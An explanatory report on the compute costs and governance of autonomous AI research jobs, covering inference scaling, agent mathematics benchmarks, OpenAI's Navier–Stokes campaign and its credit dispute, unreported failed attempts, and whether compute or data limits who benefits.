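# Access to compute for autonomous AI research, and how it is governed

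## What is an autonomous research job, and what does running one require?

An autonomous research job is a research task that an AI system pursues for hours or days with little or no human help. Such a system is called an agent. It is an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a prompt for each. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as an autonomous research agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, such as finding an idea or running an experiment.

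Autonomous research predates language models. Two decades ago, the "Robot Scientist" programme automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation, though only for yeast genomics. Current agents take questions in ordinary language and can work in many fields. The examples below come from computing and mathematics, where outsiders can most easily inspect the code, data and logs.

Every such job uses compute, meaning the chips that train or run AI systems and the time on those chips. Running a trained model is called inference, and the agent needs it for every word it reads or writes. The experiments the agent runs, such as training a small test model, use additional chip time, called experiment compute. Research compute is the sum of the two. People, companies and states differ enormously in how much of it they can afford.

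### One job, from brief to result

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, documented a job at University College Dublin in unusual detail. They asked one agent to design an image-recognition network without attention, the mechanism such networks normally use to compare one part of a picture with another. The agent then repeated the following loop about a hundred times.

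| Step | What it uses |
|---|---|
| People write the brief: the question, the design constraints, the compute budget, the working rules | Human time |
| The agent reads its log of earlier trials and, once it has access, searches the literature | Inference |
| It proposes one change, records its reasons and edits the code | Inference |
| It submits one training run to a shared cluster and ends its turn | Experiment compute |
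| It reads the result, logs it, and keeps the change only if it beats the best design so far | Inference |

The job lasted about ten weeks. The agent submitted roughly 150 training runs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. The median substantive run took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days. Early on, the researchers had to amend the brief to stop the agent from repeatedly checking whether a run had finished, because every check uses inference while the agent is only waiting.

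The agent's autonomy was a matter of degree. It chose every hypothesis and wrote all the code, but the record lists nine interventions, from issuing the brief to stopping the programme. One intervention supplied five example directions, and the agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five. A single early hypothesis produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, and the final design stayed below the state of the art on a larger one. These results come from one agent working on one problem, so the proportions may not hold for others.

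The Dublin agent worked alone, but other systems launch additional agents. Faraday, the research agent in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), is instructed not to write code. It plans, hands the implementation to a coding agent, evaluates the results and adapts. The coding agent does not see Faraday's conversation, so Faraday has to tell it which chips are available and how long to work. Faraday can also check how much of the coding agent's token budget is left. Both agents use compute for inference, and the experiments need additional compute.

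How spending divides between inference and experiments depends on the research. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a researcher agent improved programs that play games of cooperation. Each trial needed two or three short calls to a language model, about 5,000 to 10,000 tokens in all, and a simulation of under a minute. The researcher agent was the largest expense, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per round of reading results and editing code. Someone with a modest budget and no cluster could pay for trials like these. The Dublin job used thousands of GPU-hours, so it required an allocation of chips no matter how little the agent cost.

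### Tokens, prices and costs

A token is a unit of text, roughly a word fragment, that developers use to measure and price the use of a model. The API price is what a developer charges outside customers per token when their programs call its model over the internet. It is easy to underestimate how many tokens an agent will use, because each new step usually sends the model everything that came before. *AIProver* (2026) compared agents that translate research mathematics into machine-checkable form and found that one system took 15 turns per attempt while another took 1.8. Nearly all of the first system's 3.1 billion input tokens came from rereading its own growing record, and it was by far the most expensive system in the comparison.

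Researchers can pay for inference by buying tokens or by reserving chips. For the systems in that comparison that ran a smaller model locally, the researchers reserved two GPUs for three days (144 GPU-hours) and counted the whole reservation, whether or not an agent was using the chips. A token buyer pays only for use. Whoever holds chips gets cheap inference if there is enough work to keep them busy.

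A frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, pays for the chips, power and upkeep that its own jobs require. Its API price is the wrong measure of that cost, because the price may be well above it or, if the laboratory is trying to win customers, below it. When capacity is short, internal research also costs the laboratory revenue, because the chips running it cannot serve paying users at the same time.

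Training is a separate expense, which the developer pays once per model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explained the difference between training and inference to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, by comparing a model to an employee. Training is like the employee's schooling, and inference is like the time they spend on a task. A report written in 1,000 minutes should be better than one written in ten. More schooling improves all later work at little extra cost per task, but the employer has to pay for extra time on every report.

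### Better results from the same model

Inference scaling means getting better results from the same model by using more compute when it runs. The simplest way is to have the model reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps, then criticising and revising its draft before it answers.

Another way is to make parallel attempts at the same task and keep the best, which requires a reliable check that can recognise a success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.1, that is about 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty.

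Cooperating agents divide the work instead of repeating it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a lead agent split questions among subagents, which together beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to the system using enough tokens on the problem. Agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, according to the same report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The percentage is a poor guide to research in general because the models date from 2025 and the gain was largest on questions that split naturally into parts, such as listing the board members of many companies.

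*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that inference scaling ends the rough equality between users of the same AI model. While developers improved models mainly by training them on more compute, every customer of a given model got much the same quality. Once quality also depends on inference, a user can buy more inference and concentrate the spending, putting perhaps 1,000 times the usual compute into one hard mathematics problem. Ord notes that OpenAI already charged ten times more for access to the version of its models that used the most inference. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), illustrates the former equality with Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money buys a better Coke than the one the poorest customer drinks.

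The earlier version also has a rule of thumb for the size of the effect, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a user who uses 100 times more inference compute gets about the same performance as from a model trained with 25 times more compute (10 to the power 1.4). The rule is rough, and it fails once performance stops rising, which Ord says often happens after a few orders of magnitude. He expected the largest gains on tasks that have objectively checkable answers, need methodical reasoning, or take people a long time. Much research fits that description, most obviously in mathematics and programming.

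More recent measurements suggest that using more tokens improves results, but much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave six models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across disciplines, rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark barely changed even with several hundred times more tokens. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied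 between models by almost as much as the average gain.

In the same experiment, repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not, so extra compute helps more when answers can be checked well. Splitting a fixed budget into several shallow attempts worked best on self-contained questions. It worked worst on tasks where a model had to build on its earlier work in a persistent environment, which most research jobs more closely resemble.

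Spending more on an AI agent's attempt at a task eventually brings diminishing returns. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found this pattern in data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Human engineers complete longer tasks almost in proportion to their paid hours, but the task length each agent can manage eventually levels off as spending on tokens grows. This limits how much a rich user can improve a single answer, but not how many answers they can buy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises the case of an actor that keeps inference per task fixed and uses a growing budget to do more tasks.

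### Permission, money and skill

Access to all this depends on three things that people often confuse. The first is permission to use a capable model. A developer may sell access to anyone, offer a model or its strongest functions only to approved users (a restricted release), or keep it for use inside the company (internal deployment). An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, doesn't require the developer's permission, but, as Ord notes, the user still has to pay for inference.

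Money for compute then decides how long, how often and with what experiments the agent can work.

Skill in setting and checking the work is harder to buy by the hour. Safdar and Saadeldin concluded that the design of the workflow mattered at least as much in their run as the agent's ability. Their rule of keeping a change only if it immediately improved the result had led the agent to take small, safe steps. Skill in checking may be scarcer than skill in setting the work. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. A newcomer may lack an experienced research group's ability to tell a discovery from a result produced by a weak baseline or a lucky run, even with the same model and budget.

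*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting differences along three dimensions: availability, quality and quantity. Availability has two layers. Structural availability is whether an actor can get an agent at all, given what is on sale, what the law permits and what infrastructure exists. Accessibility is whether the actor can use it in practice, given its price, language support and the user's digital skills. It adds that a working agent needs both a model and the software around it that supplies tools and steers its steps.

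An agent's quality covers its underlying model's ability, its speed and reliability, its use of outside tools and data, and its behavioural tendencies, which Sharp and colleagues call disposition. They expect model ability and tool use to matter most for inequality. Quantity is the number of agents an actor can run. An actor with enough money can have both quality and quantity, but one with a fixed stock of chips has to trade one against the other. By Ord's arithmetic, using 100 times as much inference per task cuts the number of tasks the chips can handle at once to 1% of what it was.

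Sharp and colleagues also cite the number of agents a person can run as one reason the divide over agents differs from earlier technological ones. A better tool makes its owner more productive, but the owner still has to do the work, and everyone has the same number of hours in a day. An agent, by contrast, pursues a goal on its owner's behalf. Sharp and colleagues argue that running many agents in parallel is closer to directing a workforce than to using a better tool, and the size of that workforce depends largely on the compute budget. Their other reason is that agents can interact directly, for instance in bidding or negotiation, so contests between people become contests between their agents.

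The comparison with a workforce is based on how agents work, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that scaled delegation remains largely unmeasured. They add that several weaker agents can outperform one stronger agent, particularly if they differ in model, tools or assigned role, but that many similar agents increasingly produce the same output and the returns may fall off sharply. Users also need the knowledge to turn the output into something valuable. Some research is not suited to parallel work at all. Safdar and Saadeldin deliberately ran one experiment at a time, accepting a longer project, because simultaneous changes would have made it harder to tell which of them had caused a result.

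## What do autonomous research jobs cost?

Known costs of autonomous research jobs range from one night on a single GPU to several million dollars. Some of these figures cover only the agent's tokens, some also include the chips for its experiments, and many leave out failed attempts, which can cost far more than the successful one.

### A night on one GPU

Autoresearch is about as cheap as an autonomous research job gets. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published it in March (Karpathy, 2026). An agent tries overnight to improve a small program he wrote, which trains a language model on a single GPU. The agent follows much the same loop as the Dublin agent, except that every training run lasts five minutes.

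The fixed five-minute limit makes the trials comparable. As the blog techntrek (2026) explains, the agent may change the model's size, its attention mechanism or almost anything else in one file, so without a common time limit a change could score better merely because it made the run longer. The limit also makes the cost predictable. About 12 trials fit into an hour and about a hundred into a night, which comes to a little over eight GPU-hours of training, compared with 2,400 for the Dublin job. If a GPU rents for, say, $3 an hour, the night costs about $25 plus the agent's tokens. A real night may yield fewer trials. Nekkalapu (2026), in *I Let Karpathy's AutoResearch Agent Run Overnight!*, reported a little over 40.

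This design suits questions that a five-minute test with a single numerical result can answer. In much other research, someone first has to decide what evidence would answer the question.

### A week and $3,000

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions of this more open kind. Each came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not have found the answer online or learned it in training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model for spreadsheet-like tables has changed in character. Each paper's authors wrote the question without hinting at promising approaches, helped set a budget large enough for a serious answer, and graded the agent's paper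 as if reviewing it for the conference.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had a virtual machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of API credit, and separate credit for GPUs. The researchers gave them five days, then extended this to six when the first drafts fell short. The agents could see how much money and time they had left. They could also delegate work to subagents and send drafts to several AI reviewers, one of which cost $60 per review.

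The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals that failed and then jumped to the conclusion that no usable signal existed.

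A larger API budget would probably have changed little, because the agents could not make good use of the one they had. The persona agent spent roughly $1,000, just over a third of its budget, and the other agent spent roughly $1,200, about 40%, although the researchers had encouraged them to spend the rest. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. When the AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than rethinking their approach.

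Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two jobs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software, with the same time and API budget, and saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence is still thin because it covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had already answered the same question in their own way. The API bill also omits hundreds of GPU-hours and the days experts spent grading. Since neither agent wrote an acceptable paper, the experiment does not show what an acceptable one would cost.

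### $300 for an open problem

The price of success is easier to see in mathematics, because software can check a proof. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of these conjectures into a test. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems. Bloom chose the 68 from 652 that were open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting ones. He required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

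Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a mathematical argument. The agent has to prove the conjecture or its negation. It works without human help or internet access, but has a computer algebra system, Python and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate checker, out of the agent's reach, accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement the agent received. The attempt ends when a proof passes, or when the agent has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

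Five models each attempted all 68 conjectures once. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI launched in September 2026, resolved two. One cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) resolved none.

Epoch then let Astra try again, less systematically, with larger budgets and varied agent set-ups. Across all attempts it resolved five conjectures.

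| Problem number | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably Erdős's oldest open problem. Astra disproved it for $405, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that the whole effort cost over $220,000, including 172 failed attempts on other problems in the set. The 14 successful attempts in the table cost less than $4,600 combined, about 2% of the total. The whole effort therefore cost more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

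These prices include writing the proof in Lean, which can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages, while the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to prove a deep result that the Lean library lacked. An agent that only had to convince a human reader might therefore solve more problems for $300, but the time experts spent checking its arguments would offset part of the saving.

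### The arithmetic of failure

An attempt that succeeds stops early, and an attempt that fails uses its whole budget. The expected cost of a success is therefore

cost per success = cost of a winning attempt + failed attempts per success × cost of a failed attempt

Astra's benchmark run had 66 failures and two successes, or 33 failures per success. At $300 each, those 33 failures cost $9,900, and the average successful attempt adds about $230. Failures therefore account for about 98% of the cost per success. Adamczewski and Bloom round the total to $10,000, which they think one may consider modest for an important open problem.

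A success would have cost $10,000 with an accurate cost meter, but the real bill was a little higher. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the test ran, so the meter used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually used $545 to $572. The researchers later corrected the score by counting only solutions that had cost at most $300 at Astra's own prices, so the $405 disproof of problem 1 does not count in the benchmark. By multiplication, Astra used about $37,000 worth of tokens on all 68 conjectures.

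The success rate is also uncertain because it is based on only two successes. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 in 68 is about 0.4% to 10%, which would put the cost per success between roughly $3,000 and $80,000.

If the rate is right and each attempt independently has a 2-in-68 chance of success, then by the formula for parallel attempts, ten attempts, costing $3,000 in total, would give about a 26% chance of at least one success. A 50% chance would take about 23 attempts and $7,000.

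Epoch's repeated attempts show that neither assumption holds. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, but failed on dozens of others up to five times each. Results vary mostly between problems, not between attempts at the same problem. A mathematician who cares about one particular conjecture cannot count on a solution for $10,000, because it may cost $50 or Astra may never find one. The average is more useful to someone who can afford to try a long list of problems and will accept a solution to any of them. Problems 548 and 571, each solved once in three attempts, are the cases where trying again helped.

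The results also hint at how much it is worth to know that a problem is within reach. Most of the $220,000 went to conjectures that nobody could have distinguished from problem 74 before the first success. Once problem 74 had been solved, anyone with access to Astra could expect to solve it for less than $300.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the project's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs at once that month. Either a better model or a larger budget could explain the rise from five to 17. By then OpenAI had a model that it described as significantly more capable than Astra, and it could also spend far more than $300 on a problem. Separating the two effects would require running the same model at two budgets, or two models at the same budget.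 The count of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts were made or how much was spent on each outside solution.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most expensive job with a public cost estimate is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

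On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a singularity can form. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner as it speeds up. A smooth force acts on the fluid, and the fluid's total energy stays finite. The company published a written proof and a Lean version.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones, along with some other problems. They divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that call for a proof of smoothness, and others the versions that call for a singularity.

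Nearly 100 agents first worked together for about 50 hours on an easier problem and found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler result. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model once it was available. From time to time they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. The agents worked out the mathematics, but people chose the target, shifted resources and spread the ideas, so the job was less autonomous than an attempt in Epoch's test.

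The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean version. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens (those the model wrote rather than read), and the work on all the problems together used about 300 billion.

The written announcement gives no dollar figures. Executives told reporters on a call that solving the problem cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars.

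An outside estimate is higher, at $15 million. Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) multiplies the campaign's 300 billion output tokens by Astra's public API price. His result implies a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes alone cost $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's "several million". The other $8.5 million covers the rest of the campaign, including the problems that OpenAI set aside. Somebody who wanted to repeat the whole search, without knowing which problem would prove solvable, would need to budget the full $15 million.

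Both figures are rough and could be too high or too low. Willison notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. If it is larger than Astra, each token probably costs more to produce, but OpenAI's own cost may be well below the API price. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the model and of the tokens the agents read, and agents that exchange millions of messages read a great deal.

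The Navier–Stokes job used 130 billion tokens across 10,000 agents, or 13 million each, which comes to about $650 per agent at Astra's price. That is not much more than Epoch's failed attempts used. So the job was expensive mainly because it ran thousands of agents at once and let them build on one another's work. It is unclear how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the stronger model, since OpenAI has not reported what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on the same problem.

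### The rival team and the rumour

OpenAI started its effort because of a rumour about two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex heavily. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of a singularity for the Euler equations with an outside force. They had not solved the Millennium problem, but they said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of it. Once word of their progress reached OpenAI, the two mathematicians hurried out their papers, and Buckmaster's statement appeared about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

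Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from his work with Alpöge. The two had put all their drafts into Codex, and he asked whether the new model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to keep Alpöge off a joint paper because Alpöge works for a competitor, and that when Buckmaster threatened to make their exchanges public, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" Quanta Magazine found that the parties' accounts of these conversations differed.

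OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. It acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and pointed out that its own Euler result covers a different case, without an outside force. The company also said it had offered to make a joint announcement with the pair and show them all its prompts.

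The public evidence does not settle the question of training data. Similarities between the two approaches would prove little, because both teams relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed over several years. Their method stacks an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. It lacked a smooth outside force, which both AI-assisted teams appear to have supplied. The $6.5 million does not include the cost of this earlier work.

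OpenAI does not dispute the effect of the rumour. Its researchers heard that a hard problem had been solved and started spending the same day. Willison compares this with computer security, where word that a flaw exists is now enough for somebody's agents to find it. He asks whether news of an unpublished proof could likewise lead others to spend millions of dollars to get there first. People who hear such a rumour learn which problems resemble number 74 in Epoch's results, and so avoid part of the cost of failed attempts. The people who did the slow early work bear that cost themselves and may then lose the race to a company that can put 10,000 agents on the last step. Axios adds that such a company may also sell its rivals the tools they work with.

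### Whether the proof is right

The price of a result means little if the result is wrong. In November 2026, mathematicians trusted the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution more than the paper. Lean checks only the code, so someone still has to confirm that the written proof makes the same argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), from a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, compared the two and found that they differ. In one lemma, for instance, the written proof claims something stronger than the Lean code proves. The Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

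Hansen does not think the problem is fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). He believes the code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper, and OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians must now work out what the machine-checked argument is, and OpenAI does not pay for the hours this adds to the job.

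Alpöge and Buckmaster have since claimed a stronger result. In a 79-page paper posted on 20 November, they argue that a calm fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted that nobody outside the team had yet checked the result, and the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

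### The missing bills

Reporting only successes can make autonomous research look much cheaper than it is. In Epoch's data, the cheapest solutions to each of the five problems cost a total of $1,586, but the full bill was more than 130 times as high. If Epoch had published only those solutions, the report would have been accurate, but readers would have concluded that famous open problems cost about $300 each to solve.

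Most announcements of AI mathematics resemble that short list. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that people announce successes but not failures, and often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much compute they used. Adamczewski and Bloom built their test partly in response, using a list of problems fixed in advance and a published budget. Epoch AI adds that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have released little about how they obtained them. By that standard, OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes is unusually informative, since it gives the number of agents, the hours and the output tokens, including tokens for problems it did not solve. Outsiders would still have to guess at a price to estimate the cost.

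Papers written by AI have the same gap. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can generate many papers cheaply, submit them all to conferences and report only the acceptances. Reviewing is inconsistent enough for this to work. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A system that writes mediocre papers will therefore get some accepted if its owner pays for enough of them. The cost per accepted paper is meaningful only if the developer also discloses the number of submissions. The developers of the AI Scientist, an earlier paper-writing system, did so when they submitted three manuscripts to a workshop and one was accepted.

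To work out what a job cost, an outsider would need the number of attempts, the number of tokens read and written, the price of those tokens or the chip-hours used to process them, the compute used for experiments, and some record of human help. Much of this is in the logs an agent produces anyway, but most of the systems Ding and colleagues surveyed came without logs.

The best-known result has no published cost. On the same day as the second Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof-checkers within a day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved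 the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that the computing power behind the proof is central to whether an individual could repeat it. The claim in its title may well be right, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it because Alpöge has not disclosed how much of the company's computing power he used.

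## Does compute limit who benefits more than data does?

An autonomous research job needs data as well as compute. Data here means everything the job uses as evidence, from published papers and gene sequences to company records and the logs that users of AI systems leave behind. The argument that compute does more than data to limit who benefits has four premises:

1. A trained model already contains the public knowledge that most users need.
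2. Anyone can copy data at little cost, while a chip-hour serves only one job at a time.
3. More compute gives better results.
4. Where software can check results, as in mathematics and programming, a job produces its own data.

If all four are true, two people with the same model differ mainly in how much compute they can pay for. The argument can hold even in fields where research depends heavily on data, because it is about differences between people, and a dataset that everyone has, or that nobody has, gives no one an advantage.

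In a 2022 survey, AI researchers said they rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) questioned more than 400 of them that June and July for its *Compute Survey 2022*. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they took on. *Resource Democratization*, the peer-reviewed version by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reported one exception, which was that researchers who already used a lot of compute wanted more.

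The survey predates ChatGPT, and none of its respondents could have handed a project to an agent for a week. Researchers who have to design and run every experiment themselves can use only a limited amount of compute. Agents raise that limit, so more researchers may now be in the same position as the survey's heavy users.

### Public knowledge and private records

A model's training covers much of what has been published, and an agent can look up what the model does not remember, as Astra could in the offline library of Epoch's mathematics test. Every user of the model has the same access to this knowledge, so it gives any one of them little advantage over the others.

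Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, on present trends, the internet will not provide new data fast enough after 2028 for developers to sustain today's pace of progress. This shortage may slow development of the next model, but it does not give one customer of today's model an advantage over another.

Access to private records limits who benefits more than compute does. A drug company's failed trials, a hospital's patient files and a laboratory's unpublished measurements are not public, and no amount of inference will recover unreleased measurements. Sharp and colleagues argue that an agent's value depends heavily on what it can connect to, including proprietary databases, and that whoever controls those connections decides who benefits.

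Unlike data, chip-hours are what economists call a rival good, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. A thousand groups can study the same gene database at once, but each needs its own allocation of chips. Publishing a dataset once can therefore end a data shortage for everybody, whereas somebody has to pay for the compute used in each job.

Data can be copied for nothing, but its owners often are not allowed to publish it or do not want to. CSET released its questionnaire and analysis scripts but withheld the raw answers because the ethics rules for research on people did not allow their release. Data can also be expensive to produce. New data in biology takes laboratory staff, equipment and time, and as with chips, one project's use of these leaves less for others.

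### What ten times the compute gives

More compute improves results, as the inference-scaling tests showed, but the gains shrink, partly because many similar agents repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model, represents this repetition with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. The speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, so at λ = 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes progress only ten times as fast.

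Extra compute benefits its owner most if it can also make up for something the owner lacks. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which someone minimising costs changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

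Suppose a job's output depends equally on compute and data:

output = (½ × compute^*r* + ½ × data^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

With compute and data both at 1, output is 1. Suppose compute rises tenfold and data stays the same. At σ = 0.5, *r* is −1, so the compute term is 10⁻¹ = 0.1. The average of 0.1 and 1 is 0.55, and output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At σ = 2, *r* is ½, so the compute term is √10 ≈ 3.16. The average of 3.16 and 1 is 2.08, and output is 2.08², or about 4.3.

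| Elasticity | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The limiting input is the one where a small increase would help most, and which input that is also depends on the elasticity (σ). For the user who already has ten times the compute, doubling compute again adds 5% to output at σ = 0.5, while doubling the data adds 83%. At σ = 2, doubling compute adds 73% and doubling the data adds 21%. So a rich company can make up for missing data by buying more compute only if the two are substitutes. If they are complements, a small group with a rare dataset has something the company cannot replace with more chips.

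There do not seem to be any measurements of this elasticity for research agents, though they would do much to settle the argument. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats data, compute and model size as separate inputs, but for small and medium-sized image-recognition systems. In nearly all the cases it analyses, increasing all three inputs by 1% improves performance by less than 1%.

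### Compute and researchers in AI laboratories

The closest empirical estimates compare compute with researchers rather than data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. They collected figures on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, and measured how far the laboratories shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers.

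The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A laboratory short of chips could compensate with more thought, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As the leading models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them, so they counted experiments of near-frontier size instead of raw compute:

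number of experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ compute used to train the leading model

Here *x* reflects how well small tests predict large ones. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, *x* is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless experiments increase too.

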